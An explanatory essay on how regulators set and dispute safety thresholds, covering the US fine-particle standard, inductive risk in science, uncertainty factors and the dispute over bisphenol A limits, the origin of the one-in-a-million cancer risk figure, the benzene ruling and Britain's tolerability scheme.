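# How Scientific Safety Thresholds Are Set and Contested, and What This Teaches About AI Red Lines

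## What a safety threshold is and why data alone cannot fix it

A safety threshold is a value, or a described condition, beyond which people treat a risk as too great and some action has to follow. Regulators set thresholds for pesticides in food, solvents in factory air and radiation near reactors. Governments have agreed on one for global warming (2°C), and AI companies now write them for their own models, usually as descriptions of an ability that calls for extra safeguards or a halt. Setting a threshold depends heavily on research, but it also involves choices that measurement cannot settle, and many disputes that seem to be about data are really about those choices.

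### The parts of a limit

The United States limits fine particles in the air to a yearly average of 9 micrograms per cubic metre. These are specks of soot and dust under 2.5 micrometres across that people breathe deep into their lungs. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lowered the limit from 12 in March 2024, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the new figure on 26 June 2026. Its decision, *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency*, helps show the separate parts that make up a limit.

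Setting a threshold starts with choosing which harms to prevent. Congress did this in the Clean Air Act, which has "primary" standards for public health and "secondary" ones for public welfare. For fine particles, the health harms include heart attacks, irregular heartbeat and aggravated asthma (Vargas, 2026, *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*). The next choice is what to measure, which here is the annual mean concentration, averaged over three years. A yearly average can hide short spells of much dirtier air, and the EPA also has a separate 24-hour standard.

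The regulator next chooses the numerical limit and the margin, which is the distance deliberately left between that limit and the level at which researchers see or expect harm. The Act tells the EPA's head, the Administrator, to protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety", and leaves the size of that margin to the Administrator's judgment. Courts have also read the Act as forbidding the Administrator to consider cost or attainability at this stage. If the law had allowed cost to be considered, the Administrator might well have chosen a different limit based on the same studies.

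A limit also needs a consequence for exceeding it. A state whose air exceeds 9 risks a formal "non-attainment" label, after which it must write a plan to cut emissions. An independent committee of experts advises on these choices, but the Administrator makes the final decision and must explain any important departure from the advice.

In 2020 the committee split. Some members thought the evidence of deaths and serious illness was too uncertain to justify a change, while others pointed to studies that found associations even where the air was already cleaner than the limit required. The Administrator at the time noted that the concentrations reported across the studies averaged 13.5, above the limit of 12, and kept the limit. By 2024 the EPA had added a supplement of newer research, and the committee agreed unanimously that 12 was too high. A majority recommended a limit from 8 to 10, and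 a minority accepted 10 to 11. A new Administrator, under a new president, chose 9, the middle of the majority's range. The new evidence explains part of that change, but not why experts who had the same supplement recommended limits ranging from 8 to 11.

After another change of president, the EPA asked the court to strike down its own rule, and the court declined. On 28 August 2026, the US Chamber of Commerce and other industry groups asked the Supreme Court to review that decision (Chemnick, 2026, *Industry asks Supreme Court to scuttle Biden soot standards*).

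### Natural thresholds, targets and red lines

The word "threshold" has a second meaning, which causes confusion. A natural threshold is a point at which a system or a body changes its behaviour, whether or not anyone has set a limit there. Lake ice, for example, breaks when the load on it gets too heavy. Toxicologists generally think that acute liver poisoning also has a natural threshold, a dose below which the damage does not occur. A set limit may be at a natural threshold, well below one, or where none exists. The soot limit looks like the last kind, because researchers had found associations with illness below the old limit, and the new one came from the middle of a range of expert recommendations, not from a visible kink in the data.

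A target is a level that people try to reach, while a limit is a level they undertake not to exceed. A red line is a limit meant never to be crossed, whereas crossing many other limits only triggers more safeguards. By that standard, 9 micrograms is not a red line, because a state that exceeds it must plan how to comply and is given time to do so.

Experiments often cannot reliably reveal natural thresholds. The philosopher Heather Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, examined a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical fed rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years. Female rats on the two higher doses developed clearly more liver tumours than the undosed rats, but those on the lowest dose did not. That could mean that dioxin is harmless to rats below some dose. It could equally mean that 50 rats per group were too few to show a small effect, in which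 case the apparent threshold is an artefact of the study's size.

### What fifty animals can show

Suppose an experimenter gives a chemical to 50 rats and none develops a tumour. If each rat's true risk is *p*, the chance that all 50 escape is (1 − *p*)^50. With a true risk of 1%, that chance is about 61%, so a clean result is likely even then. The chance falls to 5% only when *p* reaches about 5.8%, so the experimenter can conclude with 95% confidence only that the risk is below roughly 6%. The same arithmetic applies to any record of "no cases so far".

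*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a shortcut to surgeons who have not yet had a disaster in some operation. If there have been no cases among *n* patients, and *n* is above 30, the upper limit on the risk is 3/*n*.

American regulators accept a lifetime cancer risk of about one in a million from chemicals that damage DNA, according to Douglas. By the same formula, showing directly that a risk is below that level would take about three million rats, all free of tumours. Douglas cites a price of about $3 million for a two-year study of 200 rats. At that rate, testing one chemical at one dose would cost $45 billion.

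Even this is optimistic, because untreated animals also get tumours and mutations, and researchers have to distinguish a small extra effect from that background. *Science and Trans-Science*, by the physicist Alvin Weinberg (1972), gives an example. A dose of 30 roentgens of X-rays doubles the natural mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to dose, then 150 millirems, close to the yearly exposure that standard-setters then allowed, would raise the rate by half of one per cent. Detecting that increase would take about 8 billion mice at 95% confidence, or 195 million at 60% confidence.

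Testing a dose thirty times larger would take only around 10 million mice, because the number required is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the effect. Experimenters therefore give animals large doses and use the results to estimate the effects of smaller ones. Their estimates rely on a dose-response curve, which relates the amount of exposure to the frequency or severity of harm. The uncertainty then lies in the shape they assume for that curve at low doses, where nobody has any observations.

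Weinberg called such questions trans-scientific, meaning questions of fact that can be stated in scientific terms but that science cannot answer. Another example was the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident. Engineers can multiply the failure rates of components to get an estimate of roughly one in ten million per reactor per year, but to check it directly they would have to run 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years. Also, no one can prove that the engineers have thought of every way a reactor could fail. This is arguably the worse problem, because more calculation cannot fix it.

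The concept is a little loose. Weinberg also applied it to the behaviour of individual people, which varies too much to predict, and to judgments about which research is worth doing, which are not questions of fact. *Science and Trans-Science*, a letter to *Minerva* with the same title as the essay the journal had published, objected that the concept mixed questions science can never answer with those it cannot answer yet. The objection is fair, and it matters for thresholds. No one will ever run the experiment on eight billion mice, but a better understanding of how radiation damages cells could still narrow the range of plausible curves. A regulator who is told that a question is beyond science should ask whether science can never answer it or cannot answer it yet.

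Weinberg mainly wanted scientists to be candid about where their knowledge stops. In the bitter public argument of the time over low-level radiation, neither side would admit that the question was unresolvable. The dispute eased because reactor builders learned to keep emissions to a hundredth of the permitted level or less. Regulators were lowering the standard to match because the industry could meet a stricter limit, not because of any new evidence from experiments on mice.

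### How much evidence is enough

Even where experiments are feasible, someone has to decide when the evidence is sufficient. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this decision cannot be purely scientific. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so whoever accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want much more assurance that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. The customary levels of statistical significance do not settle how much assurance is enough. Rudner quotes a textbook that describes the usual three, 5%, 1% and 0.3%, as products of practice with nothing sacred about them.

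Philosophers call the chance of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*. Douglas showed that this risk extends into the details of laboratory work. For any given experiment, a stricter test of significance produces fewer false alarms but more missed harms, and a laxer test does the reverse. False alarms lead to needless regulation at industry's expense, while missed harms leave regulation too weak to protect public health. Only a bigger or better experiment reduces both errors at once.

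Pathologists have examined the same liver slides from female rats in a dioxin study three times: for the original 1978 study, in 1980 at the EPA's request, and in 1990 at the paper industry's request. They counted a different number of tumours each time. The seven experts in 1990 had a new classification system meant to make diagnosis clearer, but they still could not agree, so they voted. A pathologist who calls every borderline lesion harmless will understate the danger, and calling them all cancer will overstate it. Studies usually guard against such bias by hiding each animal's dose from the pathologists, but that was impossible here because the higher doses had visibly poisoned the liver.

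On Douglas's account, values may help decide how much evidence to demand, but they may never count as evidence themselves. For example, a toxicologist should not treat her hope that dioxin is safe as a reason to believe it is.

In the best-known reply, *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) argued that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses and let others act on them, rather than accept or reject the hypotheses. Suppose a batch of polio vaccine has passed its tests. A physician inoculating a child and a vet inoculating a pet monkey have the same evidence but need different degrees of assurance. No single verdict of "safe" will suit both, but they can use the same probability because each can combine it with what is at stake in their own case.

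There is a lot to be said for this. The soot law comes fairly close to it, since scientists assess the evidence and a political appointee answers for the number. Rudner anticipated this reply and objected that reporting a probability already means accepting a hypothesis, namely that the probability has that value. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, though he ranked the objection among the most serious difficulties for the probabilistic view. On its own, the objection seems to reach its conclusion too quickly. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument but gives a stronger one for the same conclusion, based partly on the form in which advisers have to communicate their results to policy makers.

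The slides provide a stronger answer. By the time anyone can report a probability that dioxin causes cancer, pathologists have already classified the borderline livers, and the official who receives the figure cannot see how they did it. A similar problem arises even with the 50 clean rats. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues, as Jeffrey might have, that reporting the full range of uncertainty candidly is better than passing on a cautious upper bound, which can backfire in later decisions. But the paper also points out that different starting assumptions, each meant to be neutral, can give conflicting advice when there are no cases to go on, so somebody has to choose one. The division of labour is therefore worth having at the final step, where the official weighs the stakes, but it cannot be complete. Scientists can at least publish how the answer changes with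 each defensible reading of the slides.

### Arbitrariness, drift and capture

If every threshold contains judgment, the presence of judgment cannot be what makes one bad. Three failures are worth looking for instead.

A threshold is arbitrary when nobody can give a reason related to the harm for setting it there rather than somewhere quite different. A conventional threshold need not be arbitrary. When the evidence supports several values about equally well, people still have to pick one, and a familiar round number is easier to enforce and compare. Nine micrograms is conventional in this sense; 8.8 would probably have done as well, but a limit of 2 or 40 would have needed a very different explanation. The judges who reviewed the limit asked whether the EPA had explained its departure from the 2020 decision and whether it had enough evidence for the new level. Vargas reports that they found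 for the agency on both questions, without requiring proof that 9 was uniquely correct.

Drift occurs when what a threshold permits changes, or fails to change with the evidence, without an open decision. The Clean Air Act guards against standards falling too far behind the science by requiring a thorough review every five years. But what a standard permits can also change while its number stays the same. In April 2026, several states and a number of health and environmental groups sued the EPA for not having named the areas that exceed the new soot limit. The duty to write new clean-up plans does not begin until the agency names those areas, so a long enough delay loosens the limit without an announced change.

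Capture occurs when those a threshold is meant to restrain control the threshold or the evidence behind it. Lobbying and lawsuits are not enough to show capture. The industry groups now before the Supreme Court, for example, are arguing in public to judges who may reject their case. Influence over the evidence is harder to see. The paper industry asked for the 1990 rereading of the dioxin slides, and Maine relaxed its dioxin rules as a result. That is a good reason to examine how the readers reached their count, but it does not prove capture. Toxicologists had begun to revise the categories for rat liver damage in the mid-1980s, and a panel that simply wanted to please its client probably would not have needed to vote.

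## How a safe dose is calculated from animal tests

Regulators set most limits on food additives, pesticides and packaging chemicals with one calculation. Toxicologists find a daily dose that does animals no visible harm, and regulators divide it by a safety factor, usually 100. The calculation assumes that the chemical has a threshold, a dose below which it does no harm. Regulators use other methods for substances that they assume have no safe dose, such as many carcinogens.

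### From a feeding study to a daily limit

Toxicologists feed a chemical to several groups of rats or mice, each at a different daily dose, and leave one group undosed for comparison. A long study lasts two years, and a shorter standard one lasts 90 days. The toxicologists examine the animals for damage and choose a critical effect, usually the harmful change that appears at the lowest dose, because a limit low enough to prevent it should prevent the others too.

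The highest tested dose at which no harm appears is the *no observed adverse effect level*, or NOAEL. Dividing it by safety factors, which many toxicologists now call uncertainty factors, gives a daily limit for people:

daily limit = NOAEL ÷ (10 for species × 10 for people × any further factors)

Suppose rats show no harm at 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day. Dividing by 100 gives 0.1 mg/kg, or 7 mg a day for a 70 kg adult. If nobody has tested whether the chemical affects reproduction, a regulator may divide by another 10 for the missing data, which leaves 0.01 mg/kg, or 0.7 mg a day.

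Experts have a lot of discretion in choosing the further factors. Bennekou, Allende and colleagues (2026) advise the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) on this choice in *Guidance on default values and uncertainty factors*. They recommend a factor of 2 when a 90-day study has to stand in for a long-term one. They recommend no standard factor for missing studies, and ask experts to justify one case by case. The extra 10 in the example is therefore a judgment about how much to allow for missing evidence, and it lowers the limit as much as the entire factor for differences between people.

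Regulators usually call the resulting dose an *acceptable daily intake* for additives and pesticides and a *tolerable daily intake* for contaminants, while the EPA calls its version a *reference dose*. The World Health Organization (WHO) first defined the acceptable intake as a daily dose that over a lifetime "appears to be without appreciable risk". *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* (Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp, 2013) points out that nobody has given "appreciable" a binding numerical meaning. One proposal is fewer than one extra mild case per 100,000 people, which is far too rare for an animal study to detect.

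### Where the factor of 100 came from

Lehman and Fitzhugh, of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), proposed the factor in 1954. Martin and colleagues describe the choice as arbitrary. In 1957 an expert committee of WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization accepted it "in the absence of any evidence to the contrary". The committee gave a loose list of reasons for a wide margin: species differ in sensitivity, far more people than test animals would eat the chemical, some of them would be ill, their intake was hard to estimate, and additives might strengthen one another's effects.

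The explanation of the factor of 100 as ten for differences between species times ten for differences among people came later, between the 1970s and the early 1980s. It left out the effects of mixtures, so the factor stayed at 100 while covering fewer dangers. In 1981 an international meeting on pesticides decided that mixtures required no change of method, because the possible combinations were unlimited and there were very few data on them.

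Toxicologists also looked for data that might support the number, as Dourson and Stara did in *Regulatory history and experimental support of uncertainty (safety) factors* (1983). In the early 1990s the toxicologist Andrew Renwick split each factor of ten into two parts, one for how the body absorbs, transforms and excretes a chemical and one for how strongly the tissues react to what reaches them. WHO's chemical safety programme adopted a modified version in 1994, using 4 × 2.5 for differences between species and 3.16 × 3.16 for those between people.

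Renwick had little data. To estimate how differently people's bodies handle a chemical, he used measurements of seven compounds, six medicines and a sweetener, in healthy adults. For five of them, the standard deviation was at most 80% of the average. On a bell curve with a standard deviation of 80%, someone at the 99th percentile would have 2.9 times the average, and he raised this to 4 because the studies were small. He admitted that his data could justify a factor of 10 for differences between species in the handling of chemicals alone, which would have left nothing for differences in how tissues react. He chose parts that multiply to 100 so that the scheme "would not require a cataclysmic re-evaluation of all possible toxicants!" The split is still useful because a toxicologist who has real measurements for one part can substitute them for the default.

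*The Future of Uncertainty Factors With In Vitro Studies Using Human Cells* argues that uncertainty factors are not arbitrary, and quotes an old maxim that an educated mind seeks only as much precision as the subject allows. That is a fair defence of using a round number, but it does not explain why the number should be 100 rather than 30 or 300. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* describes a better basis for choosing the number. Researchers would estimate how much the true factor varies from one chemical to another, and regulators would choose a default large enough to cover, say, 95% of chemicals. The default would have to be larger to cover 99%, or if the estimates were more uncertain. Regulators could then use the data to justify the number, though someone would still have to choose what percentage of chemicals to cover.

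Regulators have kept the factor of 100 largely because nobody has given them a strong enough reason to change it. An EFSA working group, in *Retrospective cumulative dietary risk assessment of craniofacial alterations by residues of pesticides*, found that it had no information casting doubt on the factor and kept it. The reasoning in 1957 was much the same. In October 2026, Bennekou and colleagues also retained the factor but called for an international expert group to re-examine its basis. Regulators around the world use it, so EFSA could not sensibly change it alone.

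### Why a weak study can give a lax limit

The NOAEL that regulators divide depends partly on which doses the experimenters chose, because it can only be one of the doses they tested. Suppose a chemical starts to damage rats' livers at 25 mg/kg. A laboratory that tests 2, 20 and 200 mg/kg will report a NOAEL of 20. One that tests 3, 30 and 300 will report a NOAEL of 3, and the limit for the same chemical will be almost seven times stricter.

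Bennekou and colleagues show this in real data. In one American database of 90-day studies, the lowest harmful dose was typically 4.2 to 5.4 times the NOAEL. In studies whose doses were no more than fourfold apart, it was only 2.6 to 2.8 times the NOAEL. When a study finds harm at every dose and so has no NOAEL, Bennekou and colleagues now suggest dividing the lowest dose by the spacing between that study's doses.

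Group size is a worse problem, because small studies can miss large effects. A company that runs one will therefore tend to get a higher NOAEL, and so a laxer limit. Suppose no undosed rats fall ill. With 10 rats in each group, a common statistical test (Fisher's exact test, one-sided, at the 5% level) would not count 3 sick rats at some dose as an effect, so that dose could pass as a no-effect dose. With 50 rats in each group, the same test would detect an effect if 5 fell ill. Martin and colleagues report that some NOAELs coincide with effects as large as 25%.

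In 1984 the statistician Kenny Crump proposed a remedy, the *benchmark dose*. The analyst fits a curve to the results from all the doses, chooses a benchmark response, such as a 10% change, and finds the dose at which the curve reaches it. The analyst then calculates the limit, starting from the lower end of the confidence interval around that dose. A small or messy study has a wide interval and therefore a lower starting point, so anyone who wants a higher limit has a reason to run a better experiment. The method also works when even the lowest dose tested did harm.

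The drawback is that someone has to choose the benchmark response. Where the curve is close to a straight line from zero, choosing 5% instead of 10% halves the starting dose. The right choice also depends on what the experimenters measured. In its previous assessment of the plastics chemical bisphenol A, EFSA used a 10% change in mouse kidney weight. In its most recent one, it used a 40% change in the proportion of one kind of immune cell.

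### Four limits for bisphenol A

Manufacturers use bisphenol A (BPA) to make hard polycarbonate plastic and the linings of food cans, and small amounts of it get into food. EFSA set its first limit in 2006 using the standard calculation. Rats and mice showed no harm over several generations at 5 mg/kg a day, so EFSA divided that dose by 100 to get a daily limit of 50 micrograms (µg) per kilogram of body weight.

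In 2015 EFSA replaced this with a temporary limit of 4 µg/kg, starting from the benchmark dose for kidney weight in mice. It used measurements of BPA in blood, instead of the default factor of 4 for differences in how mice and people handle a chemical, to convert 8,960 µg/kg in mice to an equivalent human dose of 609 µg/kg. It then divided by 2.5 for differences in how tissues react, by 10 for differences between people and by an additional 6. *Guidance on the assessment of the biological relevance of data* explains the 6. The panel thought that other effects, including changes in the mammary gland, might begin at a human dose of about 100 µg/kg, roughly a sixth of 609.

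In April 2023 EFSA cut the limit 20,000-fold, to 0.2 nanograms per kilogram (a nanogram is a thousandth of a microgram). *Re‐evaluation of the risks to public health* (Lambré, Barat Baviera and colleagues, 2023) used a new critical effect, an increase in Th17 cells, which are immune cells involved in inflammation. In the key experiment, researchers gave pregnant and nursing mice BPA in their drinking water and then examined their offspring's spleens. Among the female offspring, Th17 cells made up about 1.2% of the cells counted in undosed animals, 2.1% at the middle dose and 3.2% at the highest.

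EFSA calculated a benchmark dose of 0.53 µg/kg from these results. It chose a 40% increase as the benchmark because of how much the proportion of these cells varies among healthy people. EFSA multiplied the benchmark dose by a conversion factor of 0.0155 to get a human dose of 8.2 nanograms per kilogram. It then divided by 50, which is the usual 2.5 times 10, times an extra 2 for uncertainty. Its experts had put the probability that some other relevant effect begins below 8.2 nanograms at 57% to 73%, and they chose the 2 to bring that probability down to about 50%. EFSA rounded the result, 0.164, up to 0.2. Under the rounding rule in Bennekou and colleagues, it would be 0.16.

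Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) rejected that figure and in 2023 published a limit a thousand times higher. A review by Britain's Committee on Toxicity (COT, 2026) compares the calculations.

| Assessment | Critical effect | Starting dose in animals (µg/kg a day) | Equivalent human dose (µg/kg a day) | Divisor | Limit (µg/kg a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EFSA 2006 | Body and organ weight, rats and mice | 5,000 | None calculated | 100 | 50 |
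| EFSA 2015 | Kidney weight, mice | 8,960 | 609 | 150 | 4 |
| EFSA 2023 | Th17 cells, mice | 0.53 | 0.0082 | 50 | 0.0002 |
| BfR 2023 | Sperm count, rats | 26 and 50 (two studies) | A range of values | No single divisor | 0.2 |

Most of EFSA's cut came from the change of critical effect, which lowered the starting dose in mice about 17,000-fold between 2015 and 2023. New measurements in people made the conversion to a human dose about four times stricter, but the safety factors became three times more lenient because an extra factor of 2 replaced the earlier extra factor of 6.

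### Where the agencies disagreed

BfR mainly objects that healthy mice with more Th17 cells showed no sign of illness. The increase in cells is an *intermediate endpoint*, an early change that may or may not lead to disease. In a large American study, researchers exposed rats to BPA from the womb until age two and tested for more than 530 possible effects on the immune system, but found no harmful ones. The highest dose was 125 million times EFSA's new limit. EFSA replies that the researchers did not look for Th17 cells in mice.

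BfR also doubts that anyone knows what dose the mice in the key experiment received. They lived in polycarbonate cages, which can release BPA, and nobody had tested their feed for it. A commission of the German Research Foundation shares many of these doubts. In *Controversy on health-based guidance values for bisphenol A*, Leist, Buettner and colleagues (2024) add that ordinary rodent feed usually contains soy compounds that act like oestrogen and can affect Th17 cells, and that the raw data are not available. EFSA's conversion from mouse to human doses relied on a study that measured blood levels in one or two animals at a time, and for only an hour after dosing, when 24 hours would have been appropriate. BfR estimates that this conversion alone made the limit 10 to 100 times too low.

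BfR chose reduced sperm count in rats as its critical effect. To account for uncertainty, EFSA multiplied fixed factors, while BfR gave each source of uncertainty a range of possible values, combined the ranges and looked for a dose that would protect 99% of people with 95% confidence. BfR's approach usefully makes the intended level of protection explicit, but Martin and colleagues warn that the results of such methods depend on the shapes that analysts assume for the ranges.

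COT attributes the thousandfold gap to a difference of two orders of magnitude in the equivalent human doses, together with the different treatment of uncertainty. The published figures suggest that the treatment of uncertainty mattered much less. Applying EFSA's conversion factor for rats and its divisor of 50 to BfR's lower starting dose of 26 µg/kg gives about 86 nanograms. That is more than 500 times EFSA's unrounded figure and less than half of BfR's 200. Most of the gap therefore comes from the choice of effect, and of the studies and species that went with it.

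EFSA has a good answer to the charge that its limit depended entirely on one odd result in mice, the effect on Th17 cells. Lambré and colleagues found that the benchmark doses for effects on ovarian follicles, sperm motility and uric acid were no more than seven times higher than the one for Th17 cells. Without the Th17 result, the same method would still have given a limit of about a nanogram at most, so the critics also had to reject the studies of those other effects.

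The European Medicines Agency (EMA) rejected the main intermediate endpoints. In a joint report with the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), EMA (2023) argued that lower follicle counts and slower sperm do not by themselves show reduced fertility, and that rodents can compensate for slow sperm. EMA accepts an intermediate endpoint only with direct evidence that the change lies on the causal path to the disease, while EFSA will infer that link from the evidence as a whole. The agencies concluded that they could not agree because their purposes, methods and definitions of harm differ.

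This is the problem of inductive risk again, because the two agencies' mistakes would have different consequences. EMA judges medicines, where a false alarm over packaging could deprive patients of a useful treatment, while EFSA advises on something that nearly everyone eats. That may justify different demands for evidence, but it does not fix the mouse study's weaknesses. The critics seem right that the study cannot support a limit as exact as 0.2 nanograms. It is less clear whether BPA does harm at doses far below the old limits. COT reviewed two newer studies of male offspring whose mothers had received BPA in pregnancy. One reported less mobile sperm after doses starting at 0.4 µg/kg, and the other found no reproductive effects at 25 µg/kg.

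### What followed

Whether people's intake counts as a health concern depends on which limit is used. Leist and colleagues estimated that adults took in about 0.1 to 0.4 µg/kg a day from food, using data from 2008 to 2012. That is at most a tenth of EFSA's 2015 limit, between half and twice BfR's, and 500 to 2,000 times EFSA's current one. Intakes have probably fallen since then, but EFSA judged the excess too large for this to change its conclusion and declared a health concern for every age group.

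The EU adopted a ban on BPA in materials that touch food in December 2024. It took effect the next month, and most of industry had 18 months to comply. New food packaging that contains BPA has been off the market since 20 July 2026, the date given in Cygan's *Rewolucja w sklepach. Niedługo wchodzi zakaz* (2026). Some kitchenware will follow in 2027, according to az-online's *EU beschließt drastisches Verbot*. The ban also covers other bisphenols, as a precaution. The EU could act without settling the dispute between its agencies because a ban does not require calculating how much BPA should be allowed to seep out of a can.

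Other regulators have reached different conclusions. In 2024 the FDA reviewed four studies of sperm, gave more weight to the two that found no effect, and kept its NOAEL of 5 mg/kg, the same dose EFSA had started from in 2006. COT sided with BfR in June 2026, partly because doing its own full assessment would have taken too long.

Leist and colleagues suggest repeating the mouse experiment with additional, higher doses to see whether Th17 cells keep rising and whether the animals develop inflammation. Europe's regulators mostly assess studies that others have published or submitted. The commission would like regulators to have the power to order such an experiment when the evidence conflicts this badly.

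## How much risk is tolerated when no dose is assumed safe

For radiation and many chemicals that damage DNA, regulators assume no dose is harmless, so they cannot set a limit by dividing a harmless dose by 100. They instead use the *linear no-threshold model*, in which the extra risk of cancer is proportional to the dose down to zero, so a thousandth of the dose carries a thousandth of the risk. Any limit above zero therefore leaves some risk, and someone has to state openly how much is tolerable before a limit can be calculated.

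### From a tumour rate to a limit

Suppose eating 10 mg/kg of a chemical every day causes tumours in 10% of rats, beyond the tumours that undosed rats get. If the added risk is proportional to dose, each mg/kg a day adds a risk of 1%. An added lifetime risk of one in a million then corresponds to 0.0001 mg/kg a day, or 7 micrograms a day for a 70 kg adult.

A safety factor could have set a much higher limit. Toxicologists running a small study could miss a 10% effect and mistake 10 mg/kg for a harmless dose. If they divided that dose by 100, they would allow 0.1 mg/kg, a thousand times the limit for a one-in-a-million risk. On the straight line, people who ate that much every day would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting cancer from it.

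The straight line is an assumption. If risk rose with the square of the dose instead, the same 10% would imply much smaller risks at low doses, and so looser limits.

| Tolerated lifetime risk | Limit on a straight line (mg/kg a day) | Limit if risk rises with the square of the dose (mg/kg a day) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.0001 | 0.03 |
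| 1 in 100 million | 0.000001 | 0.003 |

At 1 mg/kg, the straight line predicts extra tumours in 1% of rats and the squared curve in 0.1%, a difference too small to detect in groups of 50. Yet if the tolerated risk is one in a million, the squared curve gives a limit about 300 times higher. Regulators usually prefer the straight line because it is simple and probably cautious. But risk could also rise steeply at first and then level off, in which case the straight line would underestimate the risk at low doses.

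### How one in a million became a standard

In 1958 the US Congress tried to avoid choosing a tolerated risk. Under the Delaney clause, a provision of food law, no additive that causes cancer in people or animals may count as safe, whatever the dose. But a chemist can only show that a food contains less of a substance than the test can detect. Farmers were fattening cattle with diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic hormone that causes cancer, and the law permitted such drugs only if they left no residue in the meat. The FDA therefore had to decide how sensitive the test must be, and so how small a residue to treat as none.

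*The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk* (Kelly, 1991) traces the FDA's number to a food scare. Shortly before Thanksgiving in 1959, inspectors found traces of a carcinogenic weedkiller in cranberries, and the health secretary asked the National Cancer Institute to help decide what levels of such substances were safe. Nathan Mantel, a statistician there, and Ray Bryan published a method in 1961 that needed a definition of "safe". They used a risk of one in 100 million for the purposes of discussion, and Mantel later said they "just pulled it out of a hat."

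The FDA proposed a risk level of one in 100 million in 1973 and changed it to one in a million in its final rule of 1977. It had specifically asked the public to comment on the risk level, but received only two comments on the proposal.

The change raises the tolerated risk a hundredfold, but it can still go with a stricter limit, because the allowed dose also depends on the curve relating dose to risk. Mantel and Bryan assumed that sensitivity to a chemical follows a bell curve, and that each tenfold cut in dose moves the exposed group one standard deviation further into its tail. For the chemical in the example, their curve allows about 0.0005 mg/kg at a risk of one in 100 million. A straight line allows only 0.0001 mg/kg, even at the higher risk of one in a million.

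The FDA called a one-in-a-million risk "essentially zero", meaning too small to deserve further attention, and said it was not defining an acceptable level of residues. Other agencies later used the figure to define acceptable levels. Kelly telephoned the White House, the EPA, Greenpeace and many others to ask where it came from. One person thought it was the chance of being hit by lightning, another had assumed that it just sounded nice, and nobody could document its origin.

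Officials did not apply the figure consistently either. Kelly cites a survey of 132 federal decisions in which the tolerated risk was about one in 10,000, and reports that the risks behind the EPA's various rules for arsenic differed by a factor of a million. In 1990 the EPA adopted a range from one in 10,000 to one in a million for hazardous waste sites, with the stricter end as a "point of departure".

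Kelly wanted looser clean-up standards because the strict ones were costing billions of dollars. The history of the one-in-a-million figure does not show that they were too strict, since a number can begin as a guess and still be reasonable. If all 340 million Americans faced a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of cancer, the expected result would be 340 cancers, or about five a year, and a regulator could defend calling that negligible. The more serious fault was that later officials treated the figure as the most risk anyone should have to bear, when the FDA had chosen it as a risk too small to bother about.

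### What counts as a significant risk

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets limits for American workplaces, instead presumed that a carcinogen had no safe level unless someone clearly proved otherwise, and its policy was to set the limit as low as industry could feasibly go. In 1978 it applied this policy to benzene, a solvent and component of petrol that causes leukaemia, and cut the permitted concentration in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Because feasibility determined the limit, OSHA did not have to estimate how many workers would get leukaemia at 10 parts per million, and it did not ask for comments on that question when it proposed the limit.

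The U.S. Supreme Court rejected OSHA's new benzene limit in 1980, by five votes to four. Justice John Paul Stevens, in the lead opinion, wrote that "safe" does not mean "risk-free". Before OSHA sets a limit, it must find that workers face a significant risk and that a change in practices would reduce it. OSHA had relied on assumptions, since the clear evidence of leukaemia came from workers who had breathed much higher concentrations.

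Stevens illustrated "significant" with two examples. A one-in-a-billion chance that a drink of chlorinated water would cause a fatal cancer would clearly not be significant, but a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour with 2% benzene significant and act on it. The two risks differ by a factor of a million, and Stevens added that the test was not a "mathematical straitjacket". Only two other justices joined that part of the opinion, but OSHA has still used a risk of one in a thousand over a working life as a guide. In 1987 it again set the benzene limit at 1 part per million, this time with an estimate of the deaths it would prevent.

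The other justices disagreed about who should make the choice. Justice William Rehnquist voted against the limit because Congress had given OSHA no indication of how much safety to require, and so had handed the agency a decision that belonged to legislators. Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for the four dissenters, objected that the court was demanding risk estimates that science could not yet supply. Marshall had a point about the evidence, and the ruling made the linear model more useful to OSHA, because the agency had to assume some curve to estimate the risk at 10 parts per million from illness at much higher levels.

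### Tolerable, but still to be reduced

Britain's regulators published the risks they tolerated as a general scheme. After the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station on the Suffolk coast, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) set out what it regarded as tolerable. HSE issued a revised version in 1992 and later extended the approach beyond nuclear power in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. It deliberately chose the word "tolerable" rather than "acceptable", because people may put up with a risk for the sake of some benefit, provided that someone keeps it under control, without agreeing that it needs no further thought.

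The scheme has two boundaries, both expressed as a person's chance of being killed in a year. HSE regards a risk above the upper boundary, about 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public, as unacceptable in all but exceptional circumstances. It regards a risk below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. A risk between the two boundaries is tolerable only if it is "as low as reasonably practicable", according to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*. English courts have taken this to mean that a company must adopt a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

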